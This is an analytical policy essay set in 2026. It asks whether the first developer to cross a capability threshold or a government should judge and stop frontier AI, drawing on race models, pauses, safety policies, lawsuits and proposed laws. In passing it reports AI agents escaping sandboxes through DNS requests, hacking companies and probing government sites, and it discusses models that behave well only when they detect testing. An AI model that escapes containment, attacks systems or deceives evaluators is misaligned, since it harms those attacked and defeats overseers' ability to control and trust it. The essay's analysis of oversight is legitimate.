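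Even honest companies might cross a threshold too close together to separate. If one crosses on 3 March and another on 20 March, a 17-day lead is a poor reason to make the first pay the full cost or to give it control over the second. A rule could treat every developer that crosses within six months as jointly first. On ChinaTalk's estimate, that window would narrowly exclude the Chinese developers, and it might well include every leading American company. The rule would then share the duty among the leading companies, but it would not settle what to require of those that cross in the seventh month.

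## Would the leading developer put safety first?

Even if everyone agrees which company crossed a threshold first, the first-developer proposal relies on that company to hold back when doing so is expensive and a rival is a few months behind. The company might understand the danger and accept it in order to win, or it might want to be careful but misjudge the danger. Researchers have built a simple mathematical model of each failure, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how well the models fit.

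### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

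A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s and wins, the second team can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to a rival. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with roughly that probability. Overtaking does not pay as long as

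s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking less care and overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader in the second case tried a safety level of 0.7, its rival's expected payoff would be 0.35 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so the rival would overtake.

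These leads are measured in units of safety, which nobody knows how to convert into months. But real leads are short. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens with more teams and with different amounts of information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

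| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every case in the table, mainly because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The table doesn't cover one exception, which occurs when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

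Information about capability also makes the race more dangerous, which complicates a proposal that needs someone to establish who is ahead. But companies already know how good their own models are, so the realistic choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing every team's capability makes the race in the table safer than leaving each team to guess about the others. At an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues find that publication never helps and can do harm. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the companies mind losing to one another.

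The model also implies a reason to avoid letting the first developer write the rules for everyone else. Doing so would make coming second worse, which raises enmity and lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain. If the winner gains only a duty to fund research and prove its AI model safe, winning is less attractive and enmity should fall. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival would also have reduced enmity if anyone could have relied on it.

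None of the percentages is a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, unequal enmities and races that unfold over time. The model also has no government, no agreements between teams and no way for a leader to use its lead for research that makes everyone safer, all of which could make a real leader more careful. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though a company also loses time when its agents break into its own research systems. Other simplifications could make the model understate the danger. It stops when the first AI appears, so it excludes disasters caused by later ones, and it assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking.

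### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, reportedly because he thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, the party with the rosiest view of it decides for them all. Nobody has to be selfish. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N well-meaning parties has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

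1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it is about 65%. In practice, developers' errors are not fully independent, because developers use similar tests and read the same research. The more their errors coincide, the closer the chance comes to 10%.

One solution is to let a single party decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule for choosing that party would work, such as picking the tallest person. If four of the five developers let the fifth decide, the chance of a mistaken step would drop from 41% to 10%. This is a good argument for giving one developer authority over the others, even if that developer isn't unusually wise.

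Unlike height, a company's lead in AI may depend on how it judges the dangers. It may reach a threshold first because it thought the dangers were small and kept going when others slowed down. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem with letting only capable parties vote, since some may be incapable only because they judged the step harmful and stopped preparing for it. If the most optimistic of the five developers always came first, the leader would wrongly go ahead whenever any of the five would have done so. The chance of a mistake would again be 41%, so letting the leader decide would not reduce it.

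The real figure presumably lies between 10% and 41%, because money, talent and chips also help a company get ahead. A defender of the leader can add that the leader knows its own model best and may be wrong less than 10% of the time. That is plausible when the question is whether the model can find software flaws, but less so when the question is whether it is aligned, because well-informed specialists still disagree about the evidence. If the five made independent errors, a majority vote would approve the harmful step less than 1% of the time, and the leader would have to be wrong even less often to do better alone.

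The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of the five could veto a safe step, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. But an AI company that presses on against its rivals' judgement stands to make a great deal of money if it is right, which should make outsiders warier of its confidence.

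### Pauses and delays in 2026

Leading companies do sometimes pause work for safety. OpenAI has done so twice since the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

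On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explained that the model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS requests, the lookups that computers use to find websites. A second OpenAI model, which monitors the one in training, detected the breach. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

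OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not published a figure, and outsiders would find one hard to estimate. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that earlier that month Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the same time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training may have freed some computing power for customers and so offset part of the cost.

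Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It introduced a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for work on alignment and security.

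Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and the two can overlap. A better way to train models to follow instructions, for example, would probably count as both. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

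Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the six-week delay. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. The rise is also weak evidence of whether investors would tolerate a year's delay if a safety problem required one.

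These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, in which a leader with a small lead takes almost no precautions. They also suggest how much a leader will restrain itself voluntarily. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks each, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Mythos for four months in early 2026, but like OpenAI, it decided for itself when to end the delay.

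### What became of promises to stop

Companies' written safety policies matter because rivals and regulators cannot base their plans on a pause that a company is free to skip. These policies have become less strict about pausing.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did, and Anthropic originally wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

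In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale, including tests that would give early warning of it, before training models at the third level. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had not written those tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. The reply is accurate on these points, but it also confirms that the company could change its commitments before they became inconvenient.

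In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if every developer adopted them, the least careful developer's safeguards would set the minimum for the rest.

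Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a version without the promise to pause alone. Its main justification was a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The total risk depends on every frontier developer, so if Anthropic paused while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

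Anthropic argues, much as the race model does, that a company that expects to be overtaken gains little by being careful alone. But neither company's exception excuses a developer that is clearly ahead. OpenAI can invoke its clause only when someone else already has a model with dangerous capabilities. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its executives believed both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. On paper, the first developer to reach a new level therefore has more of a duty to stop than the second. But the developer's own executives decide whether it is ahead, and they can honestly say they aren't sure.

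Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, and that this made later agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. Coordination does suffer when promises don't last, because a rival that stops competing with the leader has to trust that the leader will still be careful a year later, when the rival may no longer be able to catch up.

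Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause even as it was holding Mythos back for safety reasons, and nine months later it delayed its next training run. Its conduct in 2026 was better than its written commitments required. Anthropic and OpenAI may now be moving back towards rules, though either company could revise these too. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

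### Two resignations

Some insiders were not reassured by these decisions. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

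Two departures from companies that employ thousands of people don't show what most staff think, and people who resign over safety are bound to be among the most worried. Robinson's criticism still deserves weight, because the person who writes a company's safety reports sees how test results become public claims. Robinson left at about the time of OpenAI's second pause, which evidently wasn't enough to change Robinson's mind.

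Resignations can make a company more or less careful. Siddiqui lists them among the pressures behind OpenAI's more cautious tone that September. But each worried person who leaves makes the remaining staff slightly more optimistic on average, so resignations can select for optimism within a company, just as selection among companies may put an optimistic one in the lead. Worried employees who stay can still influence decisions. OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

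### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of a manufacturer doing much of its regulator's checking. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began taking large orders for a more fuel-efficient competitor. The new aircraft's engines were bigger and mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, and let a reading from a single sensor trigger it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

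The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how this failed in its final report on the MAX in 2020. During a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to play down what was new about the aircraft.

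Delegation was reasonable in principle. The FAA had delegated in various forms for decades while flying became very safe, and Boeing's engineers knew far more about the aircraft than government inspectors could. Supporters of the first-developer proposal make the same argument about frontier AI. The MAX case shows that a company's knowledge is of little use to the public if the people who have it also have a reason to keep quiet, particularly when a competitor is close.

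AI companies have been more open than Boeing in some respects. They publish long risk reports, and several disclosed attacks by their own agents in the summer of 2026. But KTVU notes that Google's model hacked three companies in May and that Google reported this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

Frontier AI differs from the 737 MAX in ways that mostly make oversight harder. Aviation engineers already knew the danger of letting one sensor control a critical system, so a fully informed inspector could have found the fault, whereas an equally informed inspector of a frontier model might not recognise a hidden aim. The FAA also had its own authority to approve aircraft, which it could delegate and take back. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. No US agency has delegated to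 frontier developers the power to approve their own models, so none can withdraw it. Nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied it, whereas an airline can stop flying a faulty aircraft.

### Can lawsuits keep the leader careful?

Boeing's managers knew that crashes lead to lawsuits, but this didn't make the company careful enough to prevent the two 737 MAX crashes, which cost it roughly $20 billion. Presumably the people in charge didn't expect a crash. Liability is a weak deterrent for an overconfident AI developer for the same reason.

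Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to frontier safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

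In the same week, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro attributed the decision to political pressure, while OpenAI linked it to the White House accord. California's suit may have contributed, but an agreement with four organisations takes time to negotiate, so OpenAI had probably planned the announcement before the state sued.

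Liability works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its shareholders' expected loss is only $500 million. If they cared only about money, they would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. The worst disasters might also leave no working courts to hear claims.

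Courts are also slow. A large case can take years, and a leader's advantage may last only months. By the time a court rules on the July 2026 attack, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk it took. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit this description. Companies would pay for near misses while they still had the money, which would give the leading developer a financial reason to avoid them. But courts would have to change how they award punitive damages, and somebody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Specialists' estimates of such probabilities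 differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

On 12 November, a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to prevent harm by blocking further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. If they won, a judge, rather than the leading developer, would decide whether frontier AI could go ahead.

Amodei wants Congress to leave liability intact, so that a careless company could not escape it by pointing to its compliance with safety rules. He also says that liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much else in Amodei's essay, agrees with him on both points.

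### Power that nobody granted

Even if the leading developer were careful, honest and able to pay for any damage, people outside it could still object that they had never chosen it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three parties able to take some step think it would be best, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it would do harm. Their paper leaves open who should get a vote. But if the step could destroy those people's livelihoods or kill them, it is hard to see why owning the right computers should entitle a developer to decide.

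A regulator gets its authority from a law, which legislators can change, whereas a leading developer would get its authority from being ahead and would lose it when a rival overtook it. If the developer also had the power to permit or stop its rivals' models, it could prevent them from overtaking it. It might do so without bad intentions, since a company that sincerely believed itself the most careful would see every rival's model as a risk.

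Being ahead also gives the leading developer a more practical kind of power, because it can use its best model before anyone else can, to speed up its own research or plan its lobbying. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that exclusive access to very capable AI could help a small group seize control of a country. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. A group that could rely on AI systems for that work would need fewer people. Similarly, employees who resign in protest would have much less influence over their company if a model could immediately take over their work.

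The people who run the companies most likely to lead do not openly ask for this power. Altman and Brockman cite the danger of concentrated power as one reason they want competition, and write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. All three have commercial reasons to sound modest, and none has offered to let a rival take charge.

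Defenders of a strong leader can answer that someone has to hold the power. Governments have armies and prisons, so a government with sole control of the most capable AI might be more dangerous than a company with it. Several competing developers would spread the power out but bring back the race. To avoid both dangers, the leader could be put in charge temporarily, perhaps for a year while it finished the safety work. But somebody would then have to make it give up its authority when it had the most capable AI in the world and no competitors. A duty to isolate its models, pay for research and prove its case to outsiders would be much easier to enforce, because the company would never have had power over anyone else.

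## Can governments judge and stop frontier AI development?

Governments should enforce such duties, because only a government can impose them on every developer in its territory. A company's promise binds at most that company. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A law covering both companies would restrict the rival directly.

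Governments also have a better claim than companies to accept risks on other people's behalf. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, many of the dead would never have used it or owned shares in its developer. They would have had no chance to refuse the risk, but voters can at least remove a government that lets developers take too much of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's US midterm elections, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The poll doesn't show which rules they want, and some were probably concerned about electricity bills.

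This is a strong argument for letting a government refuse permission, but a much weaker one for believing that officials would know when to refuse. As of December 2026, they have had little practice.

### The laws in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report certain safety incidents to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), but the act gives no official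 the power to stop a model.

The supporters of California's SB 53 never meant it to let the state judge and stop frontier AI development. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions, and the state checks their claims about them. This depends on companies giving the state their real plans. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need their own law.

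New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York can therefore update some requirements without passing another statute. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of the three states requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

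The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, even without an alert from its scientific panel. But the duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they mostly don't cover a research model that never leaves an American laboratory, such as the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

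The US federal government has no comparable law. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary procedure instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could design a biological virus but not break into a bank's computers might not count.

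The US government's main specialists in testing AI work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models under agreements with their developers. It is underfunded, has no confirmed director and cannot restrict a model, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The announcement of Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave it no stated authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Trump has also ruled out federal regulation of AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force is expected to examine how the government learns of AI incidents and what it could do about them under existing law.

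### Two interventions in June 2026

Formally, no federal official decides whether an American company may release a model. But in August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for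 everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and coordinate with the government on future models.

In the other case, OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied without a formal order because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

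"Regularly" is too strong for two interventions in one month, one of which shut down a model already public, though there may have been other, undisclosed interventions. But ARI is right about the criteria. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

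The legal basis for these actions is thin. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress did not design them to take a chatbot offline. If a company delays a launch because officials asked it to, it has no order to challenge in court.

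The Fable 5 case shows that a government can stop a public model within hours. It is much harder to tell whether officials judged the danger correctly. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Officials may have had classified reasons for disagreeing, but they disclosed no specific threat.

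### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for a federal law

Both companies want Congress to replace this ad hoc approach with a statute. Their plans differ most on whether anyone could stop a developer from going ahead. The table adds ARI's plan for comparison.

| Plan | Who tests models | Who can stop one | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, before release | Not CAISI | Nothing through the evaluation |
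| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Regulators | Training, internal use or release |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Development, internal use or release |

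OpenAI proposes compulsory testing by CAISI, but a developer could release its model whatever the result, and could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. The plan relies on other pressures, including liability for severe harm and conditions on government contracts. Several of its provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines.

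Anthropic published its framework eight days later. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should be tested as airliners are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

Anthropic's later draft bill made this power much narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could act only if it foresaw near-term harm, on the scale that California calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge might well have let OpenAI's July hacking test proceed under this rule, because the evidence that the agents would attack anyone was scattered through the company's logs.

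Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail the five principles for a stronger law that Amodei outlined on 30 November. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training and internal use. Every frontier developer would let evaluators work inside the company. A qualified agency, perhaps CAISI, would set capability thresholds that companies could pass only with matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no numbers.

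The remaining principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. Amodei aims to keep people involved and prevent an AI from building its successor alone.

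Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and would normally start using it immediately to develop the next one. If it had to wait 90 days, it would lose the new model's help for half of each cycle, but staff could keep working with the old model. The wait would therefore delay development by less than 90 days per cycle, while giving evaluators time to study the new model before anything depended on it. Ninety days is still much longer than the 14-day wait Anthropic has imposed on itself.

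Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The plans also differ on state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the states' rules into federal law and then override the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could cancel those laws years before CAISI had the methods to replace them. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state rules, but a few weeks after it became public, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to demand more. His later position is safer because there is no federal law to replace California's, which already works.

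### Can officials judge a model they did not build?

Government testers know less about a new model than the people who trained it. Khan says they lack access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent, but that a government could acquire all three. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory and assigning a permanent oversight team to each developer, like the one the Federal Reserve keeps at each of the largest banks.

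More staff would help a government judge narrow claims, such as whether a model can break into a given network. They would not settle whether a very capable model is aligned, because even the best specialists disagree about that. But a legislature can decide who bears the burden of proof. If the law required the developer to prove its case, an official who found the proof inadequate could refuse permission without having a better theory of alignment.

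A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and clean their exhaust only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment in the boot, and American regulators exposed the deception in 2015. The European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure.

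Officials can examine what a model does in ordinary work, including inside the company, much as a road test measures a car's emissions in normal driving. Incident reports, logs and unannounced inspections would all help. They are less reliable than a road test, because a capable model might suspect that someone reads the logs too, and it could deceive without anyone programming it to. Officials should treat a clean test result as weak evidence of good aims, and rely more on precautions that would still work if the model's aims were bad.

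### Slow laws and fast orders

Congress may take several years to pass a law, and AI can change completely in that time. Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Putting a law into effect can also take years. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

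A legislature can reduce the problem by creating an agency once and letting it revise the details, as New York has done. ARI would have a regulator review its standards on a fixed cycle and issue emergency orders for dangers that arise between reviews. The two interventions of June 2026 showed that the executive branch can act quickly, perhaps too quickly.

Whether a developer can release a model before the agency finishes evaluating it matters as much as the agency's speed. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer can release the model if the evaluation takes too long. If the developer had to wait for approval instead, an understaffed agency could delay safe models for months. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so licensing at that pace would amount to a ban. A sensible compromise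 would let the agency extend its deadline if it gave written reasons, which the company could challenge in court.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. The firms may lobby, write the first draft of the rules or hire the regulator's officials. AI regulation is vulnerable to capture because so few people understand frontier models and most of these people work for the developers.

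According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies have read the administration's secret framework, while developers of open models, which anyone can download, were largely left out of the preview. This has already given the large companies an advantage, because a start-up cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen.

Rules can also be too weak because the industry wrote them. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned that companies would support a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state ones. They recall that Washington state passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's support when many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. OpenAI's blueprint fits their description fairly well, but Anthropic's draft fits it less well because it would let the government stop a model.

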